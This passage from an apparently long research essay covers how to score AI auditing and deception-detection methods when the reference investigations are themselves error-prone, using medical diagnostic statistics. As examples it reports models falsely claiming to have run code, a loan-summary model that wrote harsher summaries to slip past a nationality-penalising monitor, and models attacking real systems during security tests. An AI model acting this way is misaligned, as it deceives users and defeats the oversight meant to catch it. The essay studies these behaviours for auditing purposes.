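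The results matched the labels. With 5% of its parameters trained, Qwen3.6 reached a ratio of 0.64 for claiming to have run code and 0.00 for both other behaviours. Gemma 3 learned distress with a smaller fraction of its parameters trained than it needed for Greek or birds. The two other models could not reach their full level of distress with 25% or less trained.

These results are promising, but Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the method's false positive and false negative rates. Two cases in which the behaviour was present are too few to estimate sensitivity. The best fraction to train also varied. Gemma 3 needed 15–25% to recover its full distress in the comparison with other models, but 5% was enough in the comparison with other behaviours. An auditor who must choose *p* before knowing the answer may do worse than researchers who could see results across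 the whole range.

The Qwen3.6 result has another possible explanation. Developers usually train chatbots heavily not to insult people or recommend drugs, so these behaviours may be hard to teach a model even if some unusual prompt would bring them out. Claiming to have run code is closer to ordinary helpful behaviour, so any model may learn it easily. Kane and colleagues could check this by applying the same examples to a model that does not make such claims, as they did with distress.

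The prompt search behind the labels for Qwen3.6 limits their quality. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched six open models for five broad kinds of bad behaviour, including harm to users, illegal advice and false claims about the model's own actions. They used one method that gradually changes prompts to bring out a given behaviour, and another that generates and tests many prompts. The resulting catalogue has more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour and 175,000 transcripts.

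Chowdhury and colleagues also checked their positive labels carefully. An AI judge followed a list of yes-or-no questions for each behaviour, and people reviewed its verdicts over several rounds until the judge and the reviewers consistently agreed. This was necessary because automated searches exploit any gap in the questions. For example, an early version of the judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm.

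The search is therefore good evidence that Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code, but weaker evidence that the model never lashes out or recommends hard drugs. It covered only behaviours that a single prompt can trigger, so it would have missed any that build up over several turns, as Gemma 3's distress does. A catalogue of successful prompts also doesn't show how thoroughly the search covered the behaviours it didn't find. A study that uses the catalogue as a reference for whether a behaviour is absent should report how many prompts the search tried for that behaviour.

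A test of ordinary size can easily miss rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in a share *r* of responses, the probability that *n* independent responses all miss it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Xun and colleagues measured two behaviours from the WeirdChat catalogue in the small Qwen3.5 model. The model directly encouraged suicide in 2.2 of every 10,000 responses and falsely claimed to have a body in 8.6 of every 10,000. A test of 1,000 responses would have an 80% chance of missing the first behaviour and a 42% chance of missing the second. A tester would need about 13,600 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing the first at least once. A widely used chatbot gives far more responses than that, and the questions it receives are far more varied.

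A search that adapts its prompts can do much better than random sampling, so its failure to find a behaviour is stronger evidence that the behaviour is absent. But the strength of that evidence depends on the search, because another search may find a behaviour that the first one missed. *BLOOM-WILT* reports that its new method of drawing out behaviours beat a standard automated auditor in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, and that using the method changed which models looked safest.

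These mistaken labels would especially understate the accuracy of limited-parameter finetuning, which is meant to detect behaviours that prompting misses. Before the finetuning, Kane and colleagues' own test prompts brought out no false claims of running code in Qwen3.6. Without the larger search, the researchers might have labelled this behaviour absent and counted their method's correct result as a false alarm. The same could happen with a behaviour that the larger search missed. A study should therefore record "not found in 10,000 attempts" instead of "absent", and search again wherever the new method gives a positive result. It should also repeat the search for some of the negative results, since checking only the positives would make the method look better than it is.

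### Questions that may have no definite answer

Nobody knows for certain what caused the goblins in ordinary responses, but the question has an answer, and retraining could reveal it. Some other questions about a model may have no definite answer for a reference standard to record. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, make this argument about strategic deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something. To test a detector of such deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the label depends on what the model believes and wants. The paper argues that researchers currently lack such examples.

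Strategy can be hard to distinguish from reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without trying to, and a dog that whines at the door may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a view of what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications and had been rewarded by its developers for favouring certain nationalities. Because a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or simply acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people.

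Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is being deceptive, because a model that treats a scene as fiction may say something false without trying to deceive anyone. In one test of honesty, the instructions cast the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be most likely to write prompts like those in this test, it often named AI safety researchers.

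A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. Researchers sometimes establish a belief in one conversation and call the model deceptive if it contradicts that belief in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the first instruction may have changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest answer.

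Experiments can resolve many of these doubts. Researchers could vary whether the loan model has any evidence that a monitor is reading, and check whether its summaries are still harsher when it has none. If they are, a reflex is the better explanation. Smith and colleagues recommend such tests, so their argument is largely about answers that are unknown and take a lot of work to find.

A more radical claim is that some labels may be underdetermined, meaning that even complete evidence about behaviour would fit more than one of them. On this view, a belief is something we attribute to a system because it helps us predict what the system will do. We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. We are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its wants, and many combinations of the two predict the same actions. A conversation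 may also contain only statements, with no action that could expose a lie.

Some labels still have a sound basis. A model that writes in its reasoning that it will mislead the user, and then does so, is a fairly clear case of deception, and Smith and colleagues accept such reasoning as a sound source of labels for the models of 2025. But if researchers label every model that writes no such plan as honest, they repeat the mistake of assuming that a behaviour is absent because they have not found it. Training a false belief into a model does not avoid the difficulty either, because researchers still have to establish that the model holds the belief.

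Smith and colleagues expect natural examples to be at least as hard to label as designed ones, because more explanations are possible when nobody designed the situation. They expect this even though a model that uses tools and pursues a task leaves more evidence than one that answers a quiz, and they agree that actions can reveal beliefs that statements do not. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) describes a 2026 dispute that supports this expectation, over three Anthropic models that attacked real systems during security tests. There is little doubt about what the models did, but it is unclear whether they knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real. The researcher Tim Hua argued that all three had rationalised their actions, and he urged Anthropic to examine their internal states before deciding what they had believed. Anthropic has since begun to do this, and to rerun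 the models in altered versions of the situation. These experiments may settle the question, or they may show that "knowingly" was too vague to use as a label.

Auditors can avoid much of this trouble by choosing behaviours they can specify without mentioning beliefs. Smith and colleagues suggest that a concrete description of what a detector should catch is a useful target, though a different one from strategic deception. For example, a model that claims to have run code when it had no way to do so has made a false claim, whatever it believed. OpenAI's alignment blog describes AI judges that review millions of conversations for misbehaviour, quote the evidence and describe the apparent effect on the user. Such judges make errors, as the example of ice on the skin showed, but people can read the same transcript and correct them.

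The same approach works for candidate causes that are facts about training. For example, "the reward gave higher scores to answers with goblins" can be tested by changing the reward. A motive, such as "the model wanted to seem nerdy", is difficult to test until someone specifies what else a model with that motive would do. The organisers of Anthropic's auditing game tested their planted objective this way, by checking that the model also exploited errors they had never rewarded. An audit that reports a motive can be scored the same way if the auditor and the organisers agree beforehand on which new behaviours the motive predicts.

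## How errors in the reference distort a score, and how to correct for them

When researchers score an auditing method against an investigation that is sometimes wrong, some of the method's correct answers count as errors. Even a method that never errs can appear to miss a third of the true causes. If researchers know how often the investigation errs, and the method does not tend to err on the same cases, they can calculate the method's true accuracy with simple algebra. But the result depends heavily on those error rates, which nobody seems to have measured for a developer's investigation.

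### A study with 1,000 cases

Suppose researchers test an audit on 1,000 cases. The candidate cause is true in 200 of them and false in the other 800. The audit has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The reference standard is a developer's investigation with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. Suppose also that their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that within both the true cases and the false cases, the audit is equally likely to err whether or not the investigation errs.

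| | Investigation accepts the cause | Investigation rejects the cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit accepts the cause | 120 (112 true, 8 false) | 120 (48 true, 72 false) | 240 |
| Audit rejects the cause | 100 (28 true, 72 false) | 660 (12 true, 648 false) | 760 |
| Total | 220 (140 true, 80 false) | 780 (60 true, 720 false) | 1,000 |

The researchers cannot see the numbers in brackets. They assume that the 220 causes the investigation accepted are all true, so the audit appears to have a sensitivity of 120 / 220, or 54.5%, and a specificity of 660 / 780, or 84.6%. Most of the distortion comes from the 80 false causes that the investigation accepted. The audit correctly rejected 72 of them, but each of those rejections counts as a miss.

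With *p* for the prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the general formulas are:

apparent sensitivity = [*p* × Se(audit) × Se(ref) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp(audit)) × (1 − Sp(ref))] / [*p* × Se(ref) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp(ref))]

apparent specificity = [*p* × (1 − Se(audit)) × (1 − Se(ref)) + (1 − *p*) × Sp(audit) × Sp(ref)] / [*p* × (1 − Se(ref)) + (1 − *p*) × Sp(ref)]

A perfect audit would accept the 140 true causes among the 220 and reject the 80 false ones, so its apparent sensitivity would be 63.6%. An audit that repeated all the investigation's mistakes would score 100%.

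Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, rearranged the first formula to show the size of the bias:

apparent sensitivity − true sensitivity = −(1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp(ref)) × J(audit) / P(ref +)

Here P(ref +) is the share of cases the reference labels positive, and J is Youden's index, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test. In the example, the bias is −0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 / 0.22, or −25.5 percentage points. The bias is never positive for an audit that does better than guessing, and it is zero if the reference has perfect specificity.

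The causes that an investigation misses therefore have little effect on the audit's apparent sensitivity. If the investigation accepted no false causes but missed 30% of the true ones, the audit's apparent sensitivity would equal its true sensitivity of 80%. If the investigation found every true cause but accepted 10% of the false ones, the apparent sensitivity would fall to 60%. To measure sensitivity, researchers should prefer a strict reference, such as one that accepts a cause only after a retraining experiment. The causes that the reference confirms must be no easier for the audit to find than those it misses, or the errors are not independent.

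False labels matter most when true causes are rare. In the example, one candidate in five is true. If the researchers listed ten candidates per behaviour, one of them true, and both methods kept the same error rates, the audit's apparent sensitivity would fall to 41%. With two candidates per behaviour, it would be 71%. The same audit can therefore score very differently in two studies whose investigations are equally accurate.

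Errors in the reference can also rank two audits in the wrong order. A second audit with a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 70% is worse than the first on both measures, but its apparent sensitivity is 60.5%, compared with 54.5% for the first. It scores higher because it accepts more false causes, including some that the investigation also wrongly accepted. Youden's index keeps the audits in the right order as long as the errors are independent, because using the same reference and cases multiplies every audit's index by the same factor, here 0.56.

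### Undoing the distortion

To correct the sensitivity, researchers need to separate the true causes that the audit accepted from the false ones. Let *T* be the share of all cases in which the audit accepts a true cause, and *F* the share in which it accepts a false one. The researchers know only their sum:

P(audit +) = *T* + *F*

They also know how many of the causes accepted by the audit the investigation rejected. The investigation rejects a share 1 − Se(ref) of the true causes and a share Sp(ref) of the false ones. Because the errors are independent, the same shares apply among the causes that the audit accepted:

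P(audit +, ref −) = *T* × (1 − Se(ref)) + *F* × Sp(ref)

Multiplying the first equation by Sp(ref) and subtracting the second eliminates *F*:

P(audit +) × Sp(ref) − P(audit +, ref −) = *T* × J(ref)

The investigation's own positives give a similar equation for the prevalence:

P(ref +) + Sp(ref) − 1 = *p* × J(ref)

The audit's sensitivity is *T* / *p*. Dividing one equation by the other cancels J(ref) and leaves

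Se(audit) = [P(audit +) × Sp(ref) − P(audit +, ref −)] / [P(ref +) + Sp(ref) − 1]

In the example, this is (0.24 × 0.9 − 0.12) / (0.22 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.096 / 0.12 = 80%, which is the true value. The formula does not use the reference's sensitivity, so researchers can correct the audit's sensitivity without knowing how many true causes the investigation misses.

The matching formula for specificity needs only the reference's sensitivity:

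Sp(audit) = [P(audit −) × Se(ref) − P(audit −, ref +)] / [Se(ref) − P(ref +)]

This gives (0.76 × 0.7 − 0.10) / (0.7 − 0.22) = 0.432 / 0.48, or 90%.

Gart and Buck published a version of this correction in 1966, and Staquet and colleagues published another in 1981. *A Comparison of Methods to Assess Diagnostic Performance* (Umemneku Chikere, 2020) proves step by step that the two are the same, although they look different. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives equivalent formulas from patient counts.

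Researchers have sometimes tried to correct scores with another formula, published by Brenner in 1996, which moves the score in the wrong direction. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) found in simulations that it did worse than no correction. Sherwin suspects that the paper misread Brenner, whose equations give the apparent accuracy of a test whose true accuracy is known. The formula the paper tested is identical to the one for apparent sensitivity above, which supports Sherwin's suspicion. Applying it to an already distorted score distorts the score again, and in the example it would lower the audit's sensitivity from 54.5% to 41.4%.

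The Gart–Buck and Staquet correction did well in the same simulations when errors were independent, whether the reference was better or worse than the index test. It failed when the two tests tended to err on the same patients, and it could also fail when prevalence was below 10% or above 90%. At prevalences of 1% and 2%, the average corrected sensitivity was in the trillions, because the formula's denominator was almost zero in some random samples.

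### When the assumed error rates are wrong

The correction is exact only if researchers know the reference's error rates exactly. In the example, the investigation's true specificity is 90%. Other assumptions would give these results from the same table:

| Assumed specificity of the investigation | Corrected sensitivity of the audit |
|---|---|
| 100% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 63.5% |
| 92% | 72.0% |
| 90% | 80.0% |
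| 88% | 91.2% |
| 85% | 120.0% |

Near the true value, an error of one percentage point in the assumed specificity of the investigation changes the estimate of the audit's sensitivity by almost five points. The effect is this large because the formula divides by a small number, the share of cases that the investigation accepts minus its false positive rate. At the true specificity, this denominator is 22% − 10%, or 12%. At an assumed specificity of 85%, it falls to 22% − 15%, or 7%, while the numerator falls only from 9.6% to 8.4%, so the estimated sensitivity exceeds 100%.

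Medical studies have the same problem. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed a study of 261 patients with HIV that compared anal cytology, which looks for precancerous changes in a sample of cells, with a punch biopsy as the reference. Correcting for the biopsy's errors raised the cytology's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%. The correction used a biopsy specificity of 91%, which the study's researchers had taken from earlier research on women undergoing colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. If the biopsy's specificity was 95% in these patients, the corrected sensitivity is 75%, and if it was 89%, the corrected sensitivity is almost 100%.

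The correction also magnifies chance variation. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 95% for the corrected sensitivity, but they calculated it as if the 89% were an ordinary percentage of the 62 patients with a positive biopsy. A standard approximation that allows for the correction gives an interval of about 20 points either way. In the 1,000-case example, the interval widens from about 7 points either side of the uncorrected 54.5% to about 13 either side of the corrected 80%, even if researchers know the investigation's specificity exactly.

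Correcting for errors in the reference gave impossible results in two data sets on tooth decay. In one, the reference was dentists' visual inspection for decay that had reached the dentine, the layer under the enamel. The dentists found it in 21 of 407 teeth. Researchers assumed the inspection had a specificity of 99.5%, which implies that about two of the 21 teeth were healthy. A fluorescence camera and a laser pen should have cleared most of those, but the camera flagged all 21 teeth and the pen flagged 20. The corrected sensitivities were 109% for the camera and 104% for the pen.

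In the other data set, the inspectors found early decay in 92% of the teeth, although they supposedly detected only 80% of real lesions and raised false alarms in 20% of healthy teeth. No mixture of teeth could produce 92% positives at those rates, so the formula gave a prevalence of 120%.

Researchers who get an impossible result know that something in the calculation is wrong, but not what. The assumed error rates may not fit these patients, the two tests may tend to err on the same patients, or the sample may be unrepresentative by chance. A possible result doesn't prove that the assumptions are right either, and it can be close to an impossible one. In a worked example, Sherwin corrects the index test's specificity for the same 110 patients from 80% to 86% under one assumption about the reference and to 100% under another. Exact arithmetic gives an impossible 101.5% for the second figure.

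### Bounds and priors

Researchers who do not know the reference's error rates can report the range of audit accuracy that fits the data. In the 1,000-case example, the investigation's specificity cannot be below 86.8%, because the audit's sensitivity would then exceed 100%. If the errors are independent and both methods do better than guessing, the audit's sensitivity must therefore lie between 54.5% and 100%, and its specificity between 84.6% and 100%, with the uncorrected scores as the lower limits.

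Emerson and colleagues developed bounds for the opposite situation, in which researchers know the reference's error rates but not whether the two tests err together. In the example, the known rates imply that 140 of the 220 causes the investigation accepted are true, and so are 60 of the 780 it rejected. The audit accepted 120 causes from each group. At best, the 120 from the first group are all true and the 120 from the second include all 60 true causes, so sensitivity is 180 / 200, or 90%. At worst, the 120 from the first group include all 80 false causes and the 120 from the second are all false, so sensitivity is 40 / 200, or 20%. Specificity is between 75% and 92.5%.

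*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) calls this approach partial identification. A range from 20% to 90% is too wide to be very useful, but it shows how much the precise figure of 80% depends on the assumption of independence.

Bounds treat all the values inside them alike, but researchers often have some idea which error rates are likely. They can express this as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that looks for strokes on brain scans, used priors because its reference was a consensus between radiologists and the data set no longer contained their separate readings. The researchers first recalculated the software's accuracy for a grid of plausible error rates. They then drew 50,000 pairs of rates from priors centred on a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of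 98%, and corrected the results with each pair. They discarded draws that produced negative numbers of patients and reported the share they kept, because a low share suggests that the prior does not fit the data.

The same method works for the audit. Suppose the researchers know about as much about the investigation's specificity as they would from seeing it reject 90 of 100 false causes. A beta prior with parameters 90 and 10 represents this knowledge, and about 15% of draws from it give impossible sensitivities. The sensitivities from the remaining draws have a median of 76%, and 95% of them lie between 63% and 97%. This range does not include chance variation among the 1,000 cases. Auditing more cases would reduce that variation but add little to what the researchers know about the investigation, so the range would remain wide.

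A prior can also fix one of the rates. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* includes an example on colorectal cancer in which the reference is assumed to have 100% specificity and high but imperfect sensitivity, because a recorded cancer diagnosis is unlikely to be false. Without such restrictions, the model would have more unknowns than the data could determine. Researchers could reasonably make the same assumption about causes confirmed by retraining, but not about causes that a developer inferred from a correlation.

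### Labels produced by language models

AI researchers already use these formulas when a language model supplies the labels. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, studied language models that extract diagnoses from radiology reports. Those diagnoses then serve as the reference for software that reads the scans. They simulated 10,000 cases and varied the accuracy of the labels between 90% and 100%.

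At a prevalence of 10%, labels with perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity made flawless software appear to have a sensitivity of about 53%. Among 10,000 patients, the labels marked all 1,000 sick patients and 900 healthy ones as sick. The software correctly classified those 900 as healthy, but they were counted as missed cases. The paper's abstract gives the 53% figure for a specificity of 95%, but the correct figure at that specificity is 69%. At a prevalence of 90%, labels with 90% sensitivity reduced the software's apparent specificity to 53%.

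Chavoshi and colleagues also calculated the best and worst scores that software could get, depending on how its errors overlapped with the labels' errors. They considered software with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95%, at a prevalence of 10%. If the labels had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the software's apparent sensitivity could range from 63% to 100%. When the labels' specificity was below 95%, even the highest possible apparent sensitivity was lower than the software's true sensitivity.

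Most other recent work concerns AI judges that grade other models' answers. The share of answers that are correct is a prevalence, so researchers can estimate it with the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which also corrected AuditBench's success rates for its judge's errors. The formula subtracts the judge's false positive rate from the share of answers that the judge marks correct, then divides the result by the judge's Youden's index. It requires the judge's error rates but no assumption about a second test, because it corrects a single percentage instead of a two-by-two table. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating those error rates on a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also graded. The paper also provides a confidence interval and a method for choosing how many correct and incorrect answers to include in the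 set. As *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, the formula also assumes that the judge does better than guessing.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to a matching task much like that of AuditBench's judge. GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments by different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. They repeatedly resampled the 82 papers and GPT-5.4's error rates so that the confidence intervals reflected uncertainty about both.

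Three errors in 94 pairs are compatible with a false positive rate from about 1% to 9%. If most of the 65,704 pairs were dissimilar, the judge could have produced well under a thousand false matches or more than five thousand. The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates were the same for all the pairs, which is hard to confirm with 164 examples.

Measuring a judge's errors may take more human work than the judge saves. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight language models grade one another's answers to the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, which gave 56 pairs of judge and graded model. They calculated how many human labels it would take to calibrate each judge, and how many it would take to reach the same precision by having people grade a random sample of answers directly. Using the judge took fewer labels in only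 6 of the 56 pairs. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, using the judge never took fewer labels.

These calculations favoured the judges, since they assumed that judgments were free and unlimited and that finding correct and incorrect answers for calibration cost nothing. The poor results came from judges that accepted too many wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct grading. A judge that accepts nearly every answer can be highly accurate on a strong model, but its verdicts give little information about how many answers are wrong. The variance of the corrected estimate grows with the inverse square of the judge's Youden's index, so halving the index quadruples the variance.

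*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares this correction with prediction-powered inference, which does not divide by the index. In the simplest form of that method, researchers take the share of correct answers in a sample graded by people, then add the judge's acceptance rate on all the answers minus its rate on that sample. A weak judge makes this estimate less precise but cannot push it as high as 120%. However, the sample must come from the model under evaluation, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse a calibration from another model if the judge errs equally often on both.

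For unplanned behaviours, prediction-powered inference would require researchers to establish the true causes of a random sample of cases, probably by retraining. The older correction could use error rates measured elsewhere, such as on planted behaviours, if those rates are the same in both settings.

### Measuring a developer's investigation

Medical researchers usually take a reference's error rates from earlier validation studies. Sherwin began this work because of a brain scan for dementia with Lewy bodies, which was judged against a set of diagnostic criteria. A previous study had measured the criteria's sensitivity at 83% and specificity at 95%. No comparable study exists for a developer's investigation of a model.

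Developers could have several teams investigate the same behaviour without consulting one another. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* similarly recommends that several experts read the same data when a medical test needs interpretation, and that researchers use kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, to correct the index test's scores for unreliable readings. If the teams disagreed, at least one of them would have to be wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right, because teams that read the same training notes may all choose the same plausible but false cause.

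A more direct proposal is to test the investigation on planted behaviours. A developer would mix models with planted behaviours into the investigators' ordinary work without telling them which models these were. The investigators would have their usual time, tools and kinds of training data, but not the record of the planting. For each behaviour, they would accept or reject every candidate on a list containing the planted cause and several plausible false ones. Researchers could use the investigators' answers to estimate the investigation's sensitivity and specificity, and then use those estimates to correct the scores of audits on unplanned behaviours.

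The share of candidate causes that are true could differ between planted and unplanned behaviours, because the correction uses only the error rates. But the rate at which investigators accept true causes would have to be the same in both settings, and so would the rate at which they accept false ones. Choi and colleagues make the same assumption about AI judges when they require the calibration examples to be representative of correct and incorrect answers separately. The records of the planted causes would also have to be right, and the investigation's errors on unplanned behaviours would have to be independent of the audit's errors.

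Anthropic's auditing game shows how the first assumption could fail. Its teams relied on invented documents, which may not exist for an unplanned behaviour, so a test like this could make the investigation look better at finding true causes than it is. In the 1,000-case example, assuming that the investigation's sensitivity is 90% when it is really 70% would lower the audit's corrected specificity from 90% to 86% but leave its corrected sensitivity unchanged.

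False candidates that are too easy to reject would do more harm. If investigators rejected 95% of the false candidates in the test but only 90% of those in real investigations, the audit's corrected sensitivity would be 63.5% instead of 80%. For harder false candidates, researchers could use explanations that a developer seriously considered in a real investigation and later ruled out by experiment.

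The test would also have to be large. A test with 20 planted behaviours and four false candidates for each would have 80 false cases. If investigators rejected 72 of them, their specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 95%, and the lower part of that range gives impossible corrections. To keep this source of uncertainty within 10 points either way, researchers would need about 750 false cases, even if every case were independent. That would take nearly 190 behaviours, whereas AuditBench has 14 kinds.

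If a stricter investigation accepted only 1% of false causes, researchers could reach the same precision with less than a tenth as many false cases, because estimates of a low error rate vary less by chance. Developers could also ask investigators to record their evidence for each cause, and then measure the error rate separately for causes supported by an experiment and those supported only by a correlation. A combined error rate would be too high for the first group and too low for the second.

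## Combining several imperfect references

Developers who don't know how often one kind of investigation errs can still check a candidate cause in several ways. Medical researchers combine several results into one reference by applying a fixed rule (a composite reference standard) or by asking a panel of experts. In a third procedure, discrepant resolution, they apply an extra test only where the index test and the reference disagree. This needs the fewest extra tests, but it biases the results in favour of the test under evaluation.

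### Two ways to use a second reference test

Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, proposed the composite reference standard for infections such as chlamydia. The usual reference for chlamydia, cell culture, almost never gives a false positive but misses some infections. Alonzo and Pepe therefore count a specimen as infected if either culture or a second reference test is positive. The index test must not be a component of the composite.

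They compared this rule with discrepant resolution on specimens from 324 patients in China and Taiwan. The index test was an immunoassay, which detects proteins of the bacterium, and the second reference test was PCR, which detects its DNA. The immunoassay and culture were both positive in 20 specimens and both negative in 294. The immunoassay alone was positive in 7, of which PCR confirmed 4. Culture alone was positive in 3, of which PCR confirmed 2. PCR also detected infection in 2 of the 294 specimens that were negative on both other tests.

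| Reference | Specimens that need PCR | Sensitivity of the immunoassay | Specificity of the immunoassay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture alone | 0 | 87.0% | 97.7% |
| Discrepant resolution | 10 | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Composite (culture or PCR positive) | 301 | 82.8% | 99.0% |

The composite includes three infections that discrepant resolution leaves out, and the immunoassay missed all three. Two of them were among the 294 specimens that discrepant resolution never retests. The immunoassay's estimated sensitivity depends heavily on this group. If PCR had found nine infections there instead of two, the estimate under the composite would have been 66.7%.

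Retesting 294 specimens to find two infections is expensive, so Alonzo and Pepe suggest retesting a random sample and scaling up the result. In these data, retesting half of the 294 would increase the standard error of the sensitivity by only 15%.

### How more components can make a composite worse

Alonzo and Pepe's rule is an any-positive rule, meaning that one positive component makes the combined result positive. Each added component finds more of the true cases but also adds its own false alarms. An all-positive rule requires every component to be positive, so adding components reduces false alarms but misses more of the true cases.

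This example again uses 1,000 candidate causes, of which 200 are true. It assumes that each component has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and that the components' errors are unrelated. The last two columns show how an error-free audit would score.

| Reference | Wrong labels | Apparent sensitivity of a perfect audit | Apparent specificity of a perfect audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 140 | 63.6% | 92.3% |
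| Three, any positive | 222 | 47.3% | 99.1% |
| Three, at least two positive | 66 | 87.5% | 94.7% |
| Three, all positive | 132 | 98.8% | 85.9% |

Under the any-positive rule, the composite finds 195 of the 200 true causes but also accepts 217 false ones, which count as missed causes when the audit correctly rejects them. With five components, the audit's apparent sensitivity would fall to 38%. The all-positive rule accepts only one false cause but misses 131 true ones, so the audit's correct detections of those count as false alarms.

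The two-of-three rule does best here because a false cause has to pass two checks, while a true cause can fail one and still be accepted. Adding components under a majority rule helps further, and with five the perfect audit would score 96% on both measures. This improvement depends on correct components outvoting wrong ones, so it shrinks if the components tend to be wrong about the same causes.

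*Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) derives the general result that a composite using the any-positive rule is sure to improve on a single reference only if every component has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are unrelated to those of the index test. Schiller and colleagues consider these conditions unmet in chlamydia testing, the example for which Alonzo and Pepe recommended the rule. The disagreement matters for the patients in China and Taiwan, because six of the composite's 29 infections were detected by PCR alone. If PCR gave a false positive in just 1% of the 301 culture-negative specimens, about three of those six patients were uninfected.

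Scores against a composite reference, like those against a single one, change with prevalence, a problem that *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) points out. If half of the candidate causes were true instead of a fifth, the perfect audit's apparent sensitivity under the any-positive rule would rise from 47% to 78%.

Because the rule for combining results matters so much, researchers could be tempted to choose the one that gives the best score. *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, 2013) advises them to choose the rule before the study starts and to report how many patients had each combination of component results. Readers can then recalculate the test's accuracy under another rule.

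### Rechecking only the disagreements

Discrepant resolution can raise a test's score but never lower it, because only the cases where the test and the reference disagree are rechecked. Each recheck either confirms the disagreement or turns it into an agreement.

This inflates the score even if the recheck is flawless. In the earlier example, an audit with a true sensitivity of 80% disagreed with a developer's investigation on 220 of the 1,000 cases. Suppose the developer settles all 220 by retraining and makes no mistakes. Of the 120 causes that only the audit accepted, 48 turn out to be true, as do 28 of the 100 that only the investigation accepted. Adding the 48 to the 120 causes that both methods accepted gives the audit 168 successes and 28 misses, a sensitivity of 85.7%. This is too high because the successes include 8 false causes that both methods accepted, and the misses leave out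 12 true causes that both rejected.

An audit that accepted or rejected each cause by coin toss would benefit even more. After the same flawless recheck, its sensitivity would appear to be 67% instead of 50%.

The inflated 85.7% is still closer to the truth than the 54.5% that the audit scored before the recheck. Green, Black and Johnson (1998) showed that discrepant resolution can be less biased than the imperfect reference alone, though in other situations its bias is large. If the investigation had been strict and accepted no false causes, for example, the audit's uncorrected sensitivity would have been the true 80%, and the recheck would have wrongly raised it to 85%. *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method* (Hadgu, 2000) rejects the procedure altogether.

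The bias is worse if the recheck tends to repeat the index test's errors. In the extreme case, a person who settles disagreements by trusting the audit's report gives the audit a perfect score.

Medical researchers still use the procedure, sometimes under other names. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, a study of a test for respiratory viruses, used the majority result of three tests as its reference. One of the three was the test under evaluation, and the third test was run only where the first two disagreed. *Evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of two point-of-care tests for COVID-19* used an "enhanced composite reference standard" built from antibody tests, further PCR tests and hospital records, but only for patients with discordant results. Naaktgeboren and colleagues would reserve the term "composite" for studies in which every patient is meant to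 get the same components.

Investigating disagreements is still useful if it doesn't change the accuracy figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* retested discordant specimens and reported the results, but left its accuracy figures as they were.

Researchers also need to recheck a random sample of the agreements to correct the score itself. In the 1,000-case example, they could retrain for a quarter of the agreements: 30 of the 120 causes that both methods accepted and 165 of the 660 that both rejected. On average, they would find 2 false causes in the first group and 3 true ones in the second. Multiplying by four gives the missing 8 false causes and 12 true ones, which returns the estimated sensitivity to 80%. Counts as small as 2 and 3 vary a lot by chance, so the estimate would be imprecise.

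### When a test helps to decide its own reference

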